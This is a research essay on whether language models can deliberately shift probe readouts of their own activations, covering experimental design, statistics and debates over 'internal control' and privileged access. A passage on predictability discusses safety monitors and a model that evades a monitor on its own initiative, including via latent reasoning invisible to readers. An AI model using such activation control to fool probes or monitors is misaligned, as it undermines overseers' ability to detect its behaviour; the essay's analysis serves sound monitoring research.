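Failures do depend on the condition. Kowalski and colleagues found that Olmo 3 7B's copy was accurate enough in 68% of trials in the main tests, but in 99% of trials that asked for a change at one particular layer. They suggest that an instruction disturbs the writing less when the model can't act on it. If so, the excluded trials in the main tests may be ones where the instruction had an unusually strong effect. But for the GPT-OSS models, over 99% of trials were usable in both kinds of test, so exclusions don't explain their low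 scores.

Baldelli and colleagues avoided copying errors by supplying the sentence themselves, and they kept the sessions with unfinished chains. However, their preliminary check of whether models were willing to do the task excluded unfinished chains. Qwen3.5-9B did best on this check, with 98.6% of cases, but that figure covers only the 73 cases in which it finished its chain. Each of the other five models had 227 to 240 cases counted.

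The safest approach is to supply the sentence in every condition, analyse every trial in its original condition, and report how many chains finished. Results for finished chains alone, if included, should come second. A higher token limit is better than either, if the budget allows it.

In the same check, Qwen3-32B agreed to do the task in only 77% of cases. The drawback of supplying a fixed sentence in the main experiment is that it follows the reasoning even when that reasoning ends in a decision not to write it. Researchers could read the reasoning chains and mark these cases, without removing them, to see whether they drive the result.

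### Recalibrate the readout in each mode

A classifier trained on short passages may behave differently after 2,000 tokens of reasoning. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that activation probes struggle with long contexts and multi-turn conversations, and reasoning over several turns involves both.

A readout can also respond to the format of the text. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) criticises studies that take each type of reasoning from a different dataset. A probe can then tell the types apart by recognising the dataset. Similarly, if every example of one class has a reasoning block and no example of the other does, a probe can tell the classes apart by detecting the block. Training sentences from each class should therefore appear both with and without a reasoning block.

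Training a separate readout for each mode creates a different problem, because the two sets of values aren't directly comparable. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two modes in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, few of them active at once. They trained one autoencoder on text with reasoning and another on text without. The most active features had an average activation of about 9.0 with reasoning and 11.7 without. But these averages come from different features, scales and text, so they don't show that the model represents anything more weakly when it reasons.

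It is better to use the same direction in both modes and check how it behaves in each. The experimenter can place held-out labelled sentences after an empty reasoning block and after a typical chain, then record how well the readout separates the classes in each mode, along with its mean and spread. If it separates them well in one mode and poorly in the other, a smaller effect in the second mode may only mean that the readout works less well there.

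The same shift looks smaller in standard deviations when the readouts vary more, as with Cohen's d in the writing tasks. Reporting the raw shift next to the standardised one lets readers see this effect.

Scores with a fixed range need similar care. If a score is a classifier's probability times 100, a change in the classifier's input that raises the score from 50 to 60 would raise it only from 90 to about 93. If reasoning pushes all the scores towards 90, the instruction will appear to have less effect even if it moves the activations just as far. Using the classifier's output before it is converted to a probability avoids this.

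The choice of layer can also bias the comparison. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), once the reasoning was in the context, a probe could find the final answer at every depth of a model trained to reason. In a model trained without reasoning, the answer became readable only gradually, towards the last layers. These were separately trained models, so the contrast may not hold for one model in two modes, but it is a good reason to record many layers. Picking the best layer separately for each mode would favour the noisier mode. The experimenter should choose one layer using separate data and use it for both modes.

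### How many sessions it takes

The width of a confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the number of independent sessions. If intervals are four times wider with reasoning, the experimenter needs 4² = 16 times as many reasoning sessions to match the width without reasoning.

For example, suppose that 100 sessions without reasoning measure an effect to within ±0.5 points, and 100 sessions with reasoning measure it to within ±2. The interval for the gain combines the two:

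√(0.5² + 2²) ≈ 2.1 points either way

Increasing the sessions without reasoning from 100 to 1,600 reduces this only to 2.0, while adding the same number of sessions with reasoning reduces it to 0.7. Nearly all of the extra sessions should therefore be run with reasoning, even though those are the expensive ones.

Even without the extra noise, a change in an effect (an interaction) is harder to measure than the effect itself. In a balanced design, the estimate of an interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect, so it takes four times the data to get the same precision. If the interaction is also half as large as the main effect, it takes 16 times the data (Gelman 2023, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*). Similarly, according to Data Colada, if a two-group experiment on people has 100 participants, a follow-up that tests whether some condition reduces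 the effect by 70% needs 800.

Running the same session again is no help if the model always picks the most likely token, as it did in the experiments of Baldelli and colleagues, because the model would write the same chain each time. Getting 16 times as many sessions means using more sentences or sampling several chains for each. These are not equivalent. With n sentences and m chains per sentence, the standard error is

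√(B²/n + W²/(n × m))

where B is how much the true effect varies between sentences and W is how much it varies between chains for the same sentence. With 50 sentences, B = 3 and W = 12, one chain per sentence gives a standard error of 1.75 points, and 16 chains give 0.60. However many chains the experimenter adds, it can't fall below 0.42, and from there only new sentences help.

Treating all 800 chains as independent would give 0.44 instead of 0.60, making the result look more certain than it is. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, and Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) both deal with this error. One remedy is to calculate the interval by resampling whole sentences, together with all their chains. Using the same sentences in every condition also helps, because the experimenter can then compare each sentence with itself, and differences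 between sentences largely cancel.

Before the experiment, the experimenter should decide how small a gain must be to count as negligible. If the threshold is one point, an interval from −0.6 to 0.8 supports the claim that reasoning makes no important difference. An interval from −3 to 4 does not, even though it also includes zero. The intervals in Experiment 4 are more like the second interval.

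## Whether a change made through reasoning counts as internal control

If a large enough experiment showed that models move a readout further when they reason first, people who accepted the result could still disagree about whether the models control their activations or only write text that changes them. The working definition of internal control excludes any change that depends on tokens the model chose, so it classifies changes by how the model makes them. Some researchers care more about what knowledge the changes require.

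### How a model makes the change, and what it has to know

A model can change its activations by choosing words or by processing given words differently. In both cases it can rely on information that anyone could get from the text, or on information about its activations that the text doesn't reveal. These two distinctions are independent, so there are four combinations:

| | Using what anyone could learn from the text | Using information that only the model has |
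|---|---|---|
| **Choosing words** | The prompt says "bread", so the model writes about bread | The model considers several remarks and writes the one that, judging by its own activations, will move the readout |
| **Processing given words differently** | The prompt says "bread", so the model represents bread while it copies the bus sentence | The model links unexplained scores to its own earlier states and changes those states while the sentence stays the same |

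Researchers use "control" to cover different parts of this table. The working definition covers the whole bottom row. The metacognitive mechanism that Aoki and colleagues look for covers the right-hand column. Baldelli and colleagues count everything except the top left, so for them a change that passes through the model's output can still count as control.

The evidence is stronger for the left side than for the right. Nearly every model can do what the bottom left describes, and writing of the top-left kind explains at least part of the large shifts in the free-writing experiment. No model in that experiment had a significant diagonal excess, which would have been evidence for the top right. The small effects of unexplained scores on fixed sentences may belong in the bottom right.

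### The case for requiring privileged access

Aoki and colleagues say that a model has strict privileged access to a quantity if the model can access it because its internal states encode it, but an observer who knows only the model's input and output texts can't reliably recover it. They compare this to hunger, which a person can notice directly but others have to infer from outward signs. Without this requirement, a model might succeed at a control task just by reading the conversation well.

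*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about introspection. In its example, an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. If the person then correctly reports a fever, this isn't introspection, because anyone in the room could have read the thermometer.

A comparable experiment used four GPT and Gemini models. Each model wrote a sentence and then judged whether its own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is, was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after writing a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a "factual" one, whatever the true setting. In a second test, models judged their own temperature no more accurately than that of other models. But they did no better than guessing in either case, so it provides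 little evidence about models that can do the task.

Song and colleagues conclude that introspection must be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation. In a footnote, they consider a model that answers a question about its temperature by generating some text and then assessing it. They say this would not have the practical benefits of introspection, because a third party could do the same by prompting the model. By this standard, using a scratchpad doesn't count as privileged access just because the scratchpad is hidden.

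The comparison of costs is essential, as a more formal version of the criterion shows. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, consider a model that has to predict a label *y* computed from its hidden states *h* on a text *t*. They require

I(t; y) to be low and I(h; y) to be high

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Taken literally, an ordinary run can't meet this condition if *t* includes the whole context. The text determines the hidden states, so they can't contain more information about the label than the text does. An observer with the model's weights could run the model and recover everything. (The argument doesn't apply when an experimenter edits the activations, because they then no longer follow from the text alone.) Privileged access therefore has to be relative to what an observer can do with limited means.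 MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* makes this explicit by comparing the model with another model that has the same inputs, outputs and resources.

The criterion can change how we interpret a result. Singh and colleagues re-examined a task in which Ji-An and colleagues had models predict labels computed from their own activations. Classifiers that saw only the input did as well as the models. When Singh and colleagues changed the labels so that the meaning of the sentences no longer helped predict them, the models performed closer to chance.

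Some models seem to have privileged access after special training. Binder, Chua and colleagues, in *Looking Inward* (2025), found that GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on records of that behaviour did. Singh and colleagues object that training may have created the ability. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) says researchers still debate whether language models have privileged access without such training.

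Requiring privileged access makes more sense for testing self-knowledge than for defining control. If someone asks you to raise your arm, everyone who hears knows what you were asked to do, but only you can do it just by deciding to. Similarly, anyone can read in the prompt that the target is bread, but an outsider can't make the model process the bus sentence differently without adding text or editing its activations. The strict view would exclude this ability, along with the strongest effects measured on fixed text.

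Success on Aoki and colleagues' task might also prove less than they suggest. They treat it as sufficient evidence that a model uses privileged access to control its representations, but high scores, like praise, could simply make a model process the next sentence more positively. This effect would reinforce itself when a positive readout earns a high score and counteract itself when a positive readout earns a low score. If the readout started to drift upwards, it would end up higher in the first condition than in the second, as control would predict, although the model had only reacted to the numbers in the conversation. Baldelli and colleagues' objective difference is less vulnerable because it should cancel such a reaction.

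Singh and colleagues also require a second-order process before they call something introspection in the strong sense. Such a process takes a representation of another of the system's computations as its input. Using hidden states isn't enough, because a model also uses them to classify the sentiment of a sentence, and nobody calls that introspection. Baldelli and colleagues leave this requirement aside because they want to know whether models can control their activations at all.

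### The case for counting a scratchpad

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comşa and Shanahan, 2025) takes a more permissive approach to self-reports. As Song and colleagues describe this approach, a model introspects if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the description, even if the process is not immediate.

One could define a model as controlling a readout of its activations if it can reliably move that readout in whichever direction the task requires, by any means it chooses itself. Under this definition, a scratchpad would be as legitimate a means of control for a model as inner speech or mental imagery is for a person.

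Psychologists have long treated thoughts as tools of this kind. *Neal E. Miller* (Coons, 2014), a memoir of the American psychologist, describes an experiment from his doctoral research. Miller showed people the letter T before an electric shock and the number 4 when no shock would follow. Their skin's electrical conductivity came to change when they saw the T, and later when they only thought about it. Miller concluded that thoughts are responses that can act as cues for further responses. A reasoning token fits this description well, since the model produces it and then responds to it.

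The working definition also looks arbitrary because written and pasted text have the same effect. Suppose a model's entire reasoning is the sentence "I will picture a warm loaf while I copy." If an experimenter prefills that sentence instead, the activations on the bus sentence are the same. Yet the working definition counts the change as output mediation in the first run and internal control in the second, only because the model wrote the sentence in one and the experimenter supplied it in the other.

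The wide view still excludes some cases. A model that writes about bread whether it is supposed to raise or lower the readout doesn't control the readout, however much it rises, because what the model writes doesn't depend on the goal. The comparison with inner speech is imperfect, because other people can often read a scratchpad. In that respect, using one is more like talking aloud or writing oneself a note.

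### What a reader could have predicted

A designer of safety monitors may want to know only whether reading the model's reasoning would have revealed the change. One way to test this is to show a reader the reasoning without the instruction and ask the reader to predict whether the readout on the next sentence will go up or down. Hiding the instruction matters because a model that evades a monitor on its own initiative will have no such instruction in its prompt.

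A change can be unpredictable even when the model has no privileged access to its own activations. In the free-writing experiment, few readers could have guessed which sentences would score well, but some writers learned which ones did from the scores, even when the activations being scored belonged to another model. Conversely, a model might consult its own activations and then write a plainly cheerful sentence, whose effect on a sentiment probe anyone could predict.

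How predictable a change is also depends on the reader. Someone who has seen earlier scores will predict more than someone who hasn't, and someone with the weights can compute the readout exactly. Anyone who claims that a change was unpredictable should therefore specify what the reader knew and could do.

### A dispute about heartbeats

Psychologists had a similar dispute in the 1960s, when they tried to use rewards to teach people and animals to change their heart rates. A person rewarded for a faster heartbeat might just tense their muscles or breathe differently. Katkin and Murray raised this problem in a 1968 review, which Hughes (1970) summarises in *Suppression of the Galvanic Skin Response by Cognitively Mediated Behavior*. They added that thoughts can also change heart rate.

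Miller and DiCara tried to rule out muscles and breathing as the cause of changes in heart rate by paralysing rats with the drug curare and keeping them alive with artificial respiration. They rewarded changes in heart rate by stimulating the rats' brains, and the rats appeared to learn. The effect was also specific. In related experiments by Miller's group, gut activity changed little when heart rate changes were rewarded, and rewarding changes in gut activity did not alter heart rate. In *Concerning instrumental autonomic conditioning*, Katkin, Murray and Lachman still found the evidence from humans far less convincing than the evidence from animals.

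Then the effect in rats disappeared. According to *Biofeedback and Self-Regulation*, a page on a website about Miller's work, repeated and sophisticated attempts failed to restore it or explain its loss. *The Biofeedback Odyssey* (2010) still calls the underlying question open to debate.

Fixing a language model's text is meant to block the most obvious indirect route, as curare was meant to do in the rats, but other indirect routes may remain. Hughes cites Stern, who rewarded people for spontaneous changes in skin conductance and later learned that they thought the reward was for "thinking exciting thoughts". Stern warned that experimenters can never fully eliminate such thoughts in conscious people. Aoki and colleagues suspect that there is an unwritten plan behind a prefilled sentence, which would be a similar mediator.

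Specific effects are harder to explain by a mediator. *Biofeedback and Self-Regulation* mentions people who could make one arm blush and the other turn pale, and it is hard to imagine a thought that would do that. Similarly, if a model could change its activations along one random direction on a fixed sentence without changing them along similar directions, it would be hard to attribute the change to a plan to write about some topic.

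The loss of the direct effect in rats did not show that people lacked useful control. *Biofeedback and Self-Regulation* also describes patients who were paralysed by gunshot wounds and had such low blood pressure that they fainted whenever they sat up. When they could watch their own readings, they learned to raise their blood pressure, at first by thinking emotional and often sexual thoughts. It would be odd to deny that they controlled it. How they raised it made no difference to their recovery, but was the central issue for anyone studying whether the heart itself could learn.

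The word "control" did not settle this dispute either, because researchers used it in nearly opposite ways. Katkin and Murray used "controlling" for people who changed a bodily response through their thoughts, as opposed to "conditioning". *Conditioned Variation in Heart Rate During Static Breath-Holds in the Bottlenose Dolphin*, a study of dolphins that learned to slow their hearts, equates "voluntary control" with direct motor control of the heart, describes such control as unlikely, and calls the learned slowing "conditioned".

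Researchers can test for mediators much more easily in language models than Miller could in animals. He had to paralyse an animal to remove the possible mediators, and the paralysis may have had effects of its own. A chain of reasoning records every word that might have caused a change, and an experimenter can replay it under a different instruction.

### Arranging one's own situation

Philosophers distinguish between self-control at the moment of temptation and self-control by arranging one's situation in advance. A person might leave a cake on the kitchen table and not eat it, or might avoid having cake in the house. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast before they sail past the Sirens. People usually call all of this self-control, although the first kind takes willpower and the second takes foresight.

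A model asked to think about bread while copying a sentence about a bus can write about bread first. That text will affect its later activations, and the model may not have to do anything special during the copying. A model that doesn't reason first has to change its activations while it copies.

An arrangement fails when someone undoes it, for example by untying Odysseus or deleting the chain of thought. Other people can also often see the arrangement.

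But a model could also arrange a change in advance without writing anything. Even without reasoning, the activations on the tenth word of the bus sentence draw on the cached states of the instruction and the first nine words, and the model may have prepared the change in those states. Latent reasoning allows much more preparation of this kind.

### Five cases

In each of the following cases, the prompt tells a model to raise the bread readout, and the model does something before copying the bus sentence. None of these cases would count as internal control on the strict view, because the prompt names the target and the model needs no privileged information. Copying without any reasoning would fail for the same reason. If the target were an unexplained score, a case would count only if an outsider with the same conversation and similar resources could not have done as well.

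The other criteria separate the cases:

| What the model does first | Does the change pass through words the model chose? | Does it count on the wide view? | Could a reader who can't see the instruction predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the word "bread" | Yes | Yes, if the model stops doing so when told to lower the readout | Yes |
| Plans to imagine a loaf | Partly | Yes, if the plan works reliably | The direction, though perhaps not the size |
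| Writes a row of dots | Not if it writes the same dots under either instruction | Yes, if the dots help reliably | No |
| Reasons about bread, but the software deletes the chain | No change should remain | Nothing to count | Nothing to predict |
| Reasons in latent vectors | No | Yes, if it works reliably | No |

Repeating "bread" is the clearest example of output mediation, and a model needs no knowledge of its activations to think of it.

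The plan to imagine a loaf is more complicated, because the model first chooses a plan and then carries it out. The words "warm loaf" will probably raise the readout somewhat even if the model ignores the plan. To separate the effect of the words from the effect of carrying out the plan, an experimenter could replace the plan with "She pictured a warm loaf while she copied", which mentions the same things without committing the model to anything. Lindsey's control prompts worked in a similar way. If the plan raises the readout more than the replacement does, the model is probably acting on the plan. Carrying out a plan then looks much like following a user's instruction, which counts as internal control.

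A row of dots shows that the working definition needs an amendment. Suppose the model writes the same fifty dots whether it has to raise or lower the readout, and the readouts differ only when the dots are there. The change depends on tokens the model chose, so the working definition excludes it. But the text is the same in both conditions, so the words can't explain why the readouts differ. It would be better to say that a change is output-mediated to the extent that the difference between "raise" and "lower" comes from a difference in what the model wrote. This is the mediated effect that swapping chains between instructions measures. (If the model wrote ten dots for "lower" and fifty for "raise", the text would differ again, and a reader could learn the code.)

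If a change remains after the software has deleted the chain, its classification depends on what survived. A change caused by a phrase the model carried over into its visible reply is ordinary output mediation. If the software failed to clear the old cached states, the change still comes from words the model chose, but those words are no longer in the conversation, so a reader would need the full log to predict the change.

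The wide and practical views differ most on latent reasoning, in which a model keeps its intermediate results as vectors instead of words. This makes little difference on the wide view, since the model uses the results for the same purpose, but it is crucial on the practical view because there is no text to read. Latent reasoning doesn't automatically give a model privileged information, however. If the prompt contains the word "bread", the model can represent bread in its latent steps without using anything an outsider doesn't know.

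### When the dispute is only about the word

The three views agree about some cases. Under all three, a readout that drifts during a long session is not evidence of control, and neither is mentioning bread equally often under both instructions. A model would have control under all three views if it could reliably raise and lower an unexplained readout while the sentence stayed the same, and if the changes were not a simple reaction to the scores.

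When a model repeats "bread" in its reasoning, people who call this "control" and people who call it "prompting oneself" disagree only about the word, because they expect the same result from every experiment. Both can accept that pasted text would have the same effect, that deleting the text would remove the effect, and that a reader could have predicted it.

The dispute has more substance when a model uses reasoning to raise a score that nobody has explained to it. Experiments can show whether another model could have written an equally good chain of reasoning and whether a reader could have predicted its effect. Neither answer depends on how anyone defines control.

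The working definition is too narrow to define control in general. A model that could reliably move a readout up or down by reasoning would control its activations in the same sense that the paralysed patients controlled their blood pressure. With the amendment for dots, the definition is still useful for specifying what "internal" means, because it separates changes the reasoning text can explain from changes it can't.
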